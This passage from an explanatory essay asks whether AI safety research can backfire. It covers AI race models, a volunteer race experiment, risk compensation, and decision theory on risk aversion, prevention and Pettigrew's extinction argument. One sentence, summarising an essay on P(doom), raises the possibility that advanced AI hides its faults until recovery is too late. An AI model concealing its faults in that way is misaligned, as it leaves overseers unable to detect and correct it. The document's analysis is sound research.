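Here s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, A and B measure productivity, and α and β measure how well each kind of work responds to more computing power. The safety tax depends on θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance rises. If a developer multiplies the computing power for both kinds of work by c, s is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 2, quadrupling the computing power doubles performance and halves the odds of avoiding a disaster. Among identical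 developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α/β.

Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidies for one developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can do harm because rivals may take less care over safety to keep up, even if the subsidized developer is somewhat more cautious than they are. The team checked these claims by computer for selected values but did not prove them in general.

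Safety progress can also make racing less attractive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's capability passes the level that current safety can handle. The firms are "pacing" if they stay at the safe level and "racing" if they go at full speed.

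The outcome depends on the hazard, how much a firm gains from its own progress (α), and how much it loses from its rival's (β). If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. Between the two values, either pacing or permanent racing can last. The table applies these conditions with α at 2, β at 1 and a constant hazard of 0.3 above the safe level.

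| Speed of safety progress (g) | Pacing impossible below | Racing unstable above | Result at a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that stay at the safe level can still grow quickly, and so gain less by racing. But the model also allows risk compensation, where making racing less dangerous leads firms to race. Suppose g is 0.5 and researchers reduce the hazard above the safe level from 0.7 to 0.4. The firms could pace before the discovery, but can only race after it. On this model, a funder should prefer research that raises the level of capability people can handle safely over research that makes it less dangerous to exceed that level.

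Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that if each firm thinks its rival may never stop, both may race until disaster even though each would stop if the other did.

### Testing a race on volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.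 The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money.

Choosing Unsafe also meant that a player who won or tied could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this loss was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

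If people compensate for safety, they should choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk is lower. In their planned comparison, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. Participants in a 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe more often, but after the first round the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for the state of the race.

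The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor of Unsafe choices. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions, a player who was level with the opponent and had just played Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Both findings came from unplanned, exploratory analyses.

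A laboratory game like this can test whether people react to a rival in the way that models of racing assume, but not how strongly an AI company would react. A company has investors, regulators and a reputation to consider, and its decisions involve many people and take months or years. The experiment is also only an indirect test of risk compensation, because it varied the winner's private risk, whereas a new safety method would change a danger that everyone shares.

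### Do only cautious developers pay for safety?

Safety research might also do harm by slowing down cautious developers more than reckless ones. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, where "P(doom)" means the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, starts from the premise that safety methods take time and computing power. Without regulation, cautious developers adopt them and reckless developers don't. The reckless developers then pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, which leaves the safer developers with less influence.

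This argument depends on how much a safer method reduces a cautious developer's chance of being first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cautious and a reckless developer are equally likely to build the first dangerous system, and that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the cautious one is first and 15% if the reckless one is. The overall risk is then 10%, as in the running example. A new method lowers the 5% to 3% but slows the cautious developer down. It raises the overall risk only if the cautious developer's chance of being first falls from 50% to below about 42%. If the reckless developer also adopts part of the method, lowering the 15% to 13%, the overall risk rises only if the cautious developer's chance of being first falls below 30%.

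The essay acknowledges several replies of this kind. Even reckless developers may adopt some safety methods, and some methods may not slow anyone down. Investors and business customers may prefer a safer company, and a reckless company may lose time recovering from its own failures. The essay expresses doubt that investors will reward safety, and notes that advanced AI might hide its faults until it is too late to recover. Its conclusion, that more money should go to advocacy, concerns the alternatives to safety research.

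Models of competition differ on how rivals respond to a cautious company. UChicago Harris (2026), summarising a paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, reports that rivals should slow down if one company makes a credible commitment to safety. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three companies race through the last stage of AI development, and when one slows down, its rivals only partly match the slowdown. Safety work by every company reduces the risk more than a slowdown by one. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. A shared limit on research speed lowers it to 4.1%. These figures rest on assumptions that Gan describes as illustrative, but they show that safety work can reduce the risk substantially even when the race continues.

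### Does solving visible problems remove the obstacles to release?

Some writers on AI safety distinguish between problems that company leaders and governments can easily see and problems they can't. If a system gives obviously dangerous advice, its developer may delay release until researchers fix the fault. If the system also has a hidden fault that only a few specialists understand, the delay protects the public from that fault too. Fixing the visible fault may therefore bring forward the release of a system that is still dangerous.

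In Trammell's model, this would mean that the developer's estimate of S rises by more than S does. Suppose S is 2 and the developer knows it, so C is 1 and survival is 0.61. A project then raises S to 2.5, but the developer believes S is now 4 and chooses a C of 3, so survival falls to 0.30. With an accurate estimate, it would have chosen a C of 1.5, and survival would have been 0.55. Most of the drop in survival comes from the false belief, so work that reveals hidden problems, or shows how little a fix has achieved, would be especially valuable.

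One reply is that companies under competitive pressure may ignore even problems that are obvious to outsiders. If they would release the system anyway, fixing the fault is simply a benefit. Another reply is that the argument resembles many bad arguments against doing good, since almost any improvement could lead somebody to behave worse. Defenders of the argument answer that people who build more capable AI could excuse their work in the same way, by leaving it to others to use the results safely. The line between technical safety research and work that helps developers and governments agree on how dangerous a system is is also not always clear, because much technical safety research does both.

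### Evidence from real developers

There is little direct evidence of risk compensation by AI companies. Trammell's main example is RLHF, which makes language models more reliable and so may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. This effect is separate from any direct improvement RLHF makes to the models' abilities. The example is a conjecture, and Trammell is unsure whether risk compensation matters much for AI.

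Company leaders' statements fit the theory better than anything researchers have measured. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies supported him. If companies slow down to wait for safety research, faster research should shorten the wait. That would be dangerous only if the research made the systems seem safe when they weren't. However, public support for a slower pace doesn't show that a company will slow down, or that it would speed up again after a particular discovery. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading companies signed later that month, covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development.

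To measure compensation directly, researchers would need to know what a company would have released, and when, without a given safety method. They might learn this from internal records of release decisions, especially if the company held back a system and then approved it because of a new safeguard.

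## Does aversion to bad outcomes count against a project that may backfire?

A project may backfire by speeding up AI development or by making developers bolder. Once a funder has estimated how likely this is, outcome risk aversion, which concerns only how the world turns out, gives no reason in the simplest case to weigh the possibility more heavily than its probability alone would justify. A cautious funder may still want to give it extra weight, because someone who cares most about avoiding a catastrophe seems to have a special reason to avoid projects that might cause one. Outcome risk aversion can count against a project if prevention uses up something that people would still value after the catastrophe, but even then the objection is to using that up, not to the chance of backfire.

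### Three rules that give bad outcomes more weight

Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, trace the standard treatment of risk aversion to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that each extra unit of money adds less value than the one before. A utility function with this property is called *concave*. If utility is the square root of wealth, for example, 50 units for certain have a utility of 7.07, while an even chance of 25 or 75 has an expected utility of 6.83. Both options average 50 units, but the person prefers the certain one because losing 25 units would lower utility more than gaining 25 would raise it.

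Lara Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that a person may also dislike the gamble for a different reason. They may simply care more about how things go if they go badly than about how things go if they go well. Her rule, *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU), lists the consequences of an option from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. If Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least xᵢ, then

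REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The rule starts from the utility of the worst consequence, since the person is sure to do at least that well, and then adds each possible improvement. Ordinary expected utility weights each improvement by the probability of getting it, while REU weights it by r of that probability, where r is the person's *risk function*. Buchak requires that r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1 and r never falls as the probability rises. A convex function, such as r(P) = P², shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, so it gives little weight to unlikely improvements.

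Her example is a trip to the beach, with a utility of 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the expected utility is 4. To find the REU, we start with the guaranteed 2. There is a 0.8 chance of at least one more unit and a 0.4 chance of another three on top of that. With squared probabilities, the trip is worth

2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

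REU can produce choices that no concave utility function can. In a famous problem from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. In expected utility theory, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u(£1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(£5 million), and the second implies the opposite. REU allows both preferences if probabilities are squared and £5 million is worth twice as much as £1 million. The certain £1 million then scores 1 and the gamble 0.990, while the 10% chance of £5 million scores 0.020 and the 11% chance of £1 million 0.012.

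*Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, is simpler and harsher. The chooser picks a share of cases, such as the worst 20%, averages the utility over those cases and ignores the rest. The worst 20% of beach trips are all cold, so the average is 2. The worst 50% also include some warm days, and the average is 2.6. Mathematically, this is REU with an unusual risk function. If a is the share of cases that counts, r is 0 for every probability up to 1 − a and then rises in a straight line to 1:

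r(P) = (P − (1 − a)) / a.

### When the world can end in only two ways

Now suppose that there are only two possible futures, survival and catastrophe, that survival is better, and that the projects cost nothing. Let s be an option's total chance of survival. Every option has a 100% chance of an outcome at least as good as catastrophe, and a chance s of one at least as good as survival. An option with a higher s therefore stochastically dominates one with a lower s, because it is equally likely to reach the first level and more likely to reach the second. Any rule that respects stochastic dominance must rank it higher.

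The formulas give the same result. With two outcomes, REU reduces to

REU = u(catastrophe) + r(s) × [u(survival) − u(catastrophe)],

which rises with s as long as r does. A concave utility function can't change the ranking either, because any two utilities give the same ranking as long as catastrophe has the lower one.

The possibility of a backfire enters this calculation only through s. Let s₀ be the chance of survival if the funder does nothing. If, as before, success has probability p and lowers the risk by b, while a backfire has probability q and raises it by h, then

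s = s₀ + p × b − q × h.

The expected harm counts as much as an equal expected benefit. The ranking depends only on s, so the most risk-averse funder and the risk-neutral funder choose the same project.

The next table applies the rules to the running example, with a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for catastrophe.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Expected utility | REU with r(P) = P² | Average of worst 5% | Average of worst 20% |
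|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research project | 9.4% | 0.906 | 0.8208 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Alternative project | 9.6% | 0.904 | 0.8172 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Doing nothing | 10% | 0.900 | 0.8100 | 0 | 0.50 |

Expected utility, REU and the average of the worst 20% all rank the research project first, even though it is the only option that can backfire. The worst 20% of cases with that project consist of 9.4 percentage points of catastrophe and 10.6 of survival, so their average is 10.6/20 = 0.53.

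The average of the worst 5% of cases is the same for every option, because the chance of catastrophe is always above 5% and those cases are therefore all catastrophes. The risk function r is still 0 at survival probabilities of 0.90 to 0.906, so a small improvement has no effect. The rule never ranks the more dangerous option higher, but it may rank the two equally. A rule based only on the worst possible outcome has the same flaw whenever no option rules out the catastrophe. A funder who followed either rule would have no reason to reject the research project or to support any project.

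These rules apply to final outcomes, and a 13% risk after a backfire isn't one, though it may look like a worst case. The world still survives in 87% of cases after a backfire, and a world that survives then is as good as one that survives without a backfire. A third project that lowered the risk by 0.6 percentage points for certain would leave the chance of catastrophe at 9.4%, the same as the research project does, so all of these rules would rank the two equally. A funder who prefers the certain project must be concerned about something other than the chance of catastrophe, such as their own part in causing it or the reliability of the estimates.

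Risk aversion does affect how much a reduction in risk is worth. Compared with doing nothing, the research project adds 0.006 to expected utility but 0.0108 to REU, both measured as fractions of the difference between certain catastrophe and certain survival. So a funder with this risk function values the project more than a risk-neutral funder does, which matters when the project costs money. The proof also depends on there being only two levels of value, and it fails if some futures are worse than extinction or if some futures in which humanity survives are much better than others.

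### What changes when prevention costs something?

Economists have studied costly prevention since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the *self-protection* problem. Self-protection means spending money to make a loss less likely without making it any smaller, as when a householder buys a burglar alarm. Ehrlich and Becker distinguished it from *self-insurance*, which makes the loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler system does in a fire. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, gives the standard version of their model. A person has wealth w, may lose an amount L, and spends x on prevention, which lowers the probability of the loss to p(x). They choose x to maximise

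p(x) × u(w − x − L) + (1 − p(x)) × u(w − x).

The person pays x whether or not the loss occurs, so there are four possible levels of wealth to compare instead of two. Suppose the person has a wealth of 10 and may lose 8. Paying 1 cuts the probability of the loss from 0.6 to 0.4.

| | Wealth if the loss occurs | Wealth if it doesn't | Expected wealth | Expected utility if u is the logarithm of wealth |
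|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 2 (probability 0.6) | 10 (probability 0.4) | 5.2 | 1.337 |
| Payment of 1 | 1 (probability 0.4) | 9 (probability 0.6) | 5.8 | 1.318 |

The payment makes the loss less likely and raises expected wealth, so a risk-neutral person makes it. A person with logarithmic utility, a common model of risk aversion, refuses. Halving their wealth is equally bad for them whatever they start with. The payment costs them little if there is no loss, but it halves what they have left in the worst case, where they pay and the loss still happens.

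*Self-insurance, self-protection and increased risk aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1985) showed that more risk-averse people always spend more on self-insurance but not always on self-protection. The next table gives the most that people with different utility functions would pay for each of two reductions in the probability of losing 8 out of 10. Risk aversion increases from top to bottom.

| Utility of wealth w | To cut the probability from 0.6 to 0.4 | To cut it from 0.3 to 0.1 |
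|---|---|---|
| w (risk-neutral) | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Square root of w | 1.27 | 1.74 |
| Logarithm of w | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| −1/w | 0.55 | 1.15 |

When the loss is likely, the more risk-averse people are, the less they will pay. When it is less likely, moderately risk-averse people will pay more than a risk-neutral person would, but strongly risk-averse people will still pay less.

Stochastic dominance can't rank the options in such cases. In the example with a payment of 1, paying gives a better chance of having at least 9 (60% against 40%), but not paying gives a better chance of having at least 2 (100% against 60%). Peter identifies this pattern, in which each option gives a better chance of reaching some levels of wealth, as characteristic of self-protection.

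Second-order dominance is a weaker test that requires agreement only among people with increasing and concave utility functions. It doesn't settle the matter either, because paying has a higher average but a worse worst case. Light and Perlroth (2021), in *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice between $500,000 for certain and a 55% chance of $1 million. They expect most risk-averse people to take the certain money, but the usual tests can't rank it above the gamble because the gamble has the higher average. Their proposed tests require agreement only among people who are risk-averse enough. They also apply these tests to self-protection, so a definite answer requires an assumption about how strong the aversion is.

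### Why does the probability of the loss matter?

Comparing two people who face the same choice shows why the probability matters. If the less risk-averse person has already chosen their best level of spending, the question is whether the more risk-averse person would want to spend more. Peter rescales their utility functions so that both assign the same utilities to the two levels of wealth that could result. They then agree about the benefit of making the loss less likely, and can disagree only about how much utility they would lose by spending a little more.

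The more risk-averse person minds the extra cost more if the loss occurs, by some factor k₁ greater than 1, and less if it doesn't, by some factor k₂ below 1. If u′ is the less risk-averse person's marginal utility, the value of one more unit of money, the more risk-averse person wants to spend more when

p × u′(wealth after a loss) × (k₁ − 1) < (1 − p) × u′(wealth without a loss) × (1 − k₂).

The left side is the additional dislike of paying and then losing anyway, weighted by the probability of the loss, p. Risk aversion favours prevention if p is small enough, because the right side is then larger, but counts against it if p is close to 1.

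Bruno Jullien and colleagues established this kind of threshold in 1999. It depends on both people's utility functions, so no single number applies to everyone. Peter adds that it is hard to test, because the probability in the formula depends on how much the less risk-averse person has chosen to spend. Sweeney and Beard also proved an impossibility theorem. For any two people who maximise expected utility, there is some form of self-protection on which the first spends more and another on which the second does. Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, still describes clear predictions in this area as notoriously hard to derive.

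Many of the results nevertheless involve a threshold of one half. Dionne and Eeckhoudt found that with quadratic utility, risk aversion increases self-protection exactly when the probability of the loss is below one half. Gollier and colleagues explain this through the variance of wealth, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are. For a loss of size L it equals

p × (1 − p) × L²,

which is greatest when p is one half. Below that point, making the loss less likely reduces the spread. Above it, making the loss a little less likely increases the spread, because an outcome that was nearly certain becomes less predictable.

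In the running example the risk of catastrophe is 10%, well below one half. This suggests that risk aversion would normally favour spending on prevention. But the last column of the table above shows that when the loss is large, risk aversion can count against that spending for very risk-averse people, even at fairly low probabilities.

### The role of prudence

Variance doesn't fully explain the refusal to pay 1 in our example. Cutting the probability from 0.6 to 0.4 leaves the variance at 15.36 and raises average wealth, so someone who cared only about the average and the variance would pay. The person with logarithmic utility refuses because of how the outcomes are distributed around the average. Without the payment, they will probably end up poor but have a fair chance of doing well. Paying makes them likely to do well, but leaves a fair chance that they end up poorer than they could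 have been without paying.

Economists call an aversion to this kind of change *prudence*. A prudent person would rather face an additional risk when well off than when badly off. Their utility function has a positive third derivative, as the square root and the logarithm do. Gollier and colleagues illustrate prudence with two lotteries that James Mao presented to professional risk managers in 1970. The first gives a quarter chance of 3 and a three-quarter chance of 1, and the second gives a three-quarter chance of 2 and a quarter chance of 0. Both have the same average and variance. Moving from the first to the second is like buying prevention, since it makes the good result more likely and lowers both results by one. Most of the managers disliked the additional risk of a very bad result.

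Peter gives a similar example with money. A person with 200 has a 65% chance of losing 100, and can cut that chance to 35% by paying 30. The cost equals the expected saving, and the variance of their final wealth stays the same. Every prudent person declines, while a person with quadratic utility, who has no prudence in this sense, is indifferent.

Prudent people therefore tend to spend less on self-protection, the opposite of what the everyday word suggests. Louis Eeckhoudt and Christian Gollier showed in 2005 that if a risk-neutral person would spend enough to bring the probability of the loss to exactly one half, every prudent person would spend less, whether or not they were also risk-averse. When that probability is below one half, risk aversion favours more spending and prudence favours less. Gollier and colleagues compare self-protection to buying a raffle ticket, in which a person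 gives up a sure sum of money for a better chance of a good result.

The timing of the payment can reverse this conclusion. In the models described so far, the person pays and faces the risk at the same time. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, reports that Mario Menegatti studied the case in which a person pays now to reduce a later risk. In that case, prudence leads to more prevention when the probability of the loss is one half, because the payment reduces wealth in the safe period and raises expected wealth in the dangerous one. Safety research usually fits this version better, since the funder pays years before the systems in question exist. Prudence alone is therefore not a reliable argument against funding it.

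### Prevention that may fail

A safety method, like a burglar alarm, may not work. Briys, Schlesinger and Schulenburg studied unreliable prevention in 1991. As Courbage and colleagues describe their results, unreliability matters most for self-insurance, where more risk-averse people no longer necessarily spend more. Suppose a sprinkler system costs 1 and would halve a loss of 8. After a fire, an owner with a wealth of 10 would have 5 left if the system worked, 2 if they had not bought it, and 1 if they had bought it and it failed. A very risk-averse owner might therefore refuse to buy it, to avoid making the worst case worse. For self-protection, risk aversion has no clear effect even when prevention is reliable, and Briys and colleagues found the same when it might not work.

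Unreliability in this literature usually means that the prevention achieves less than the person hoped. A backfire goes further by making the loss more likely, but we can add it to the wealth example. Suppose that the payment of 1 has a three-quarter chance of lowering the probability of the loss to 0.3 and a one-quarter chance of raising it from 0.6 to 0.7. The overall probability is then

0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4,

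the same as with the reliable payment. The person again ends up with 1 or 9, with the same probabilities as before, and the expected logarithmic utility is still 1.318. REU and conditional value at risk also treat the reliable and the unreliable payment alike.

A risk-averse person may therefore refuse a costly project that could backfire, but for the same reason they would refuse an equally effective project that couldn't. This is because the payment is fixed and the size of the loss doesn't change. A backfire might also increase the loss, for example if a failed safety method led people to rely on a dangerous system. That would create a new worst case, which all three rules could count against the project.

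### Do other ways of weighting probabilities give the same answer?

REU belongs to a family of *rank-dependent* rules, in which the weight of a consequence depends on where it ranks from best to worst. In 1993, Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas applied another rule from this family, the economist Menahem Yaari's "dual theory", to self-protection. In this theory, utility equals wealth, and all risk aversion comes from the weighting of probabilities. Peter reports that greater risk aversion can again either increase or reduce spending on prevention, depending on which side of a threshold the probability falls.

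Squared probabilities show how this works. When utility equals wealth, the most a person will pay to raise the chance of avoiding the loss from s₁ to s₂ is

L × [r(s₂) − r(s₁)].

For a loss of 8, a risk-neutral person will pay up to 0.80 for any ten-point reduction in its probability. A person with r(P) = P² will pay up to 1.36 to cut the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, but only 0.24 to cut it from 0.9 to 0.8. The threshold for this function is one half, where the slope of r is 1. To cut the probability from 0.6 to 0.4, this person will pay up to 1.60, the same as a risk-neutral person. They will therefore pay 1 for that reduction, which the person with logarithmic utility refuses to do.

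Under conditional value at risk, the decision depends on what share of the worst cases is averaged. In the example, the worst 20% of cases are all losses with or without the payment, so paying lowers their average outcome from 2 to 1 and the person refuses. Over the worst 50%, paying raises the average from 2 to 2.6 because it turns some of those losses into cases without a loss, so the person pays. If the share is smaller than the probability of the loss both with and without the payment, the person rejects any payment.

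Bleichrodt (2022), in *The prevention puzzle*, asks why economic theory has so much difficulty guiding decisions about prevention. He finds that the effect of risk aversion is complex, but that prudence, loss aversion and *likelihood insensitivity* seem to contribute clearly to too little prevention. Loss aversion, or minding losses more than equal gains, makes the certain cost of prevention weigh heavily. Likelihood insensitivity means reacting too little to changes in probability, especially in the middle of the range. For example, a person may care a great deal about eliminating a danger but little about reducing its probability from 50% to 40%.

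In *When Risk Perception Gets in the Way* (2022), Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues modelled this pattern for health risks and concluded that most people do too little prevention when the risk is between 10% and 80%. The 10% in the running example is at the bottom of that range. If people react to catastrophic risks in the same way, they may undervalue a reduction from 10% to 9.4% because it changes the probability without removing the danger.

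Experiments provide some evidence for these effects. Lambregts, van Bruggen and Bleichrodt (2021), in *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity*, describe an experiment by Krieger and Mayrhofer in which more prudent people invested less in prevention, as Eeckhoudt and Gollier's model predicts. In another, by Masuda and Lee, participants did too little prevention whether the loss came at once or later. Masuda and Lee thought expected utility theory couldn't explain this and suggested probability weighting as a possible cause.

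These experiments help to explain what people do, but a funder who knows that people tend to undervalue moderate reductions in risk has a reason to correct for that tendency instead of copying it. Buchak, by contrast, defends REU as a rational way to choose. However, the insensitive pattern also satisfies her conditions as long as the risk function never falls, so those conditions alone don't distinguish reasonable weightings from errors.

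### From private wealth to public catastrophe

Gollier and colleagues mention nuclear safety and chemical regulation as public decisions that involve self-protection. The private model needs several changes before we can apply it to AI catastrophe.

The research project and the alternative cost the same, so the choice between them doesn't affect what resources the world has left if it survives or if it doesn't. There are again only two possible outcomes, and the project with the lower total risk dominates. The cost can affect whether a risk-averse funder supports either project instead of doing nothing, but it can't reverse the choice between them.

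The comparison with doing nothing depends on what money is worth after the catastrophe. In the private example, the person who pays and still suffers the loss has 1 instead of 2, which is why they might refuse. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the cost matters only if humanity survives, because otherwise nobody is left to use the money. This resembles a variation on the model that Liu and colleagues studied in 2009, in which a client pays a lawyer only if the case succeeds. Suppose the person with logarithmic utility could pay 1.67 if they avoided the loss and nothing if they didn't. The expected cost would still be 1, but their expected utility would rise to 1.549, compared with 1.337 without prevention.

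With extinction as the loss, more risk aversion leads to more spending on prevention. If extinction has a utility of 0 and the world has wealth w, the value of spending x is

s(x) × u(w − x),

where s(x) is the chance of survival. A little more spending is worthwhile as long as it raises s by a larger proportion than it lowers u. The deciding quantity is u/u′, the utility of present wealth divided by the value of one more unit of it. Gollier and colleagues trace the general form of this quantity to Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, who introduced it in 1977 as "fear of ruin", a name they credited to Kenneth Arrow. Fear of ruin measures how much a person would pay for a slightly smaller chance of losing everything. When we make a utility function more concave but keep extinction at 0, the fear of ruin increases.

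In the running example, a world that valued survival in proportion to its wealth would give up at most 0.66% of that wealth for the research project and 0.44% for the alternative. The figures rise to 1.32% and 0.88% if utility is the square root of wealth, or if the world follows REU with squared probabilities and utility equal to wealth. A risk-averse world would therefore pay about twice as much as a risk-neutral one for either project, and would still pay more for the research project, even though it might backfire.

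These figures assume that having no wealth is as bad as extinction. They also don't apply if people survive the catastrophe and need the money afterwards. A government that spent its reserves on prevention might then have less food or medicine for the survivors, and the private model would apply again. Philanthropic money can also do good before a catastrophe. If a foundation pays for safety research and the catastrophe still happens, the people it could have helped in the meantime will have gone without. A risk-averse funder may regard this as the public equivalent of paying and still losing.

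A private person can often also insure against the loss, and this may make prevention more attractive. In the earlier example, an insurer charging a fair price would charge 4.8 to cover a loss of 8 with a probability of 0.6. The insured person would then have 5.2 whatever happened. If they also paid 1 for prevention and the insurer took account of it, the premium would fall to 3.2, and they would have 5.8 for certain. Even the person who refused to pay for prevention before would now accept. Ehrlich and Becker had already noticed that insurance can encourage self-protection in this way. Ihori and McGuire (2008) point out in *National Adversity* that whole countries usually can't buy such insurance. The problem is worse for a global catastrophe, since it could destroy the insurers along with everyone they had insured.

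## What changes when some futures are worse than extinction?

So far, survival has always been better than catastrophe, so outcome risk aversion has given no special reason to reject a project that may backfire. But humanity might survive into a future worse than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship under which most people live in misery. Preventing extinction makes every future in which humanity survives more likely, including the terrible ones. A funder who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might then oppose a safety project because it would reduce the risk of extinction.

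Suppose extinction has a value of 0, and survival has a 60% chance of a good future worth +100 and a 40% chance of a terrible one worth −100. Survival then has an expected value of +20. Under REU with squared probabilities, it is worth

−100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28,

so certain extinction ranks above certain survival.

Funders, however, can only make extinction slightly more or less likely, and REU may rank small changes differently. In the running example, extinction has a 10% chance if the funder does nothing. If surviving futures divide as before, a terrible future has a 36% chance and a good one has a 54% chance. Doing nothing then has an REU of −29.88, and the research project raises it to −29.80. A funder who prefers certain extinction to certain survival should therefore still pay to reduce the risk of extinction.

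This happens because extinction now ranks between the good future and the terrible one. At these probabilities, a small increase in the probability of extinction takes more weight from the good future than from the terrible one. The next table shows how the research project's value depends on the share of surviving futures that are terrible.

| Terrible share of surviving futures | Change in expected value | Change in REU | Higher REU if certain |
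|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.60 | +1.08 | Survival |
| 20% | +0.36 | +0.50 | Survival |
| 40% | +0.12 | +0.08 | Extinction |
| 48% | +0.02 | −0.03 | Extinction |
| 60% | −0.12 | −0.16 | Extinction |

A risk-neutral funder opposes the project once the share of terrible futures passes 50%, and a funder using REU opposes it once the share passes about 45.5%. Beyond those points, a backfire counts in the project's favour because it makes extinction more likely.

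### Pettigrew's argument about hastening extinction

Risk aversion makes a much larger difference when the best futures are very unlikely. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) uses such a case to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to make it go well. Longtermists usually defend this view by calculating expected value, and Pettigrew asks what would follow if they used REU instead.

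He imagines a donor who can do nothing or give to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. In both cases the probabilities of the other futures change in proportion to their existing values.

| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
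|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extremely high level of happiness. A gift to the Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units. For comparison, saving 100 young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of happiness.

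Pettigrew then applies REU with the risk function r(P) = Pᵏ. When k is above 1.5, the ranking reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. He considers this degree of risk aversion moderate. With k at 1.5, a birdwatcher who valued every new species equally would give up an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none to see about 35 for certain.

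The reversal comes from the way REU treats small probabilities. With k at 1.5, the long happy future's chance of 1 in 100,000 gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million, while the long miserable future's chance of 1 in 10 million gets a weight of about 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future therefore gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is 100 times less likely.

To turn this calculation into a moral argument, Pettigrew needs four premises:

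- the morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, given some attitudes of the chooser's and some that morality sets;
- the correct decision theory is REU;
- choosers should use their own probabilities and attitude to risk, within reason, but take their utilities from morality;
- on present evidence, a moderately risk-averse chooser gets the highest REU by supporting the Quiet End Foundation.

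A second argument extends the conclusion to donors who aren't risk-averse. It replaces the chooser's attitude to risk with a combination of the attitudes of everyone affected, giving more weight to the more risk-averse. Pettigrew supports this with the example of a mountaineer leading a roped group of eight. She must decide without consulting the others whether to attempt a dangerous section, but she knows five of the group would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back. Since most people are risk-averse, he argues, even a risk-neutral donor may have to act as a risk-averse one would.

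Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude from this argument that something is wrong with the longtermist's theory of value, or with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. He stays neutral on which conclusion to draw and doesn't offer the argument as advice to donors. A reader could equally reject the second premise. Part of the case for REU is that it fits ordinary judgments about gambles, but few people would judge that we should hasten extinction to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of misery.

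### Replies to Pettigrew

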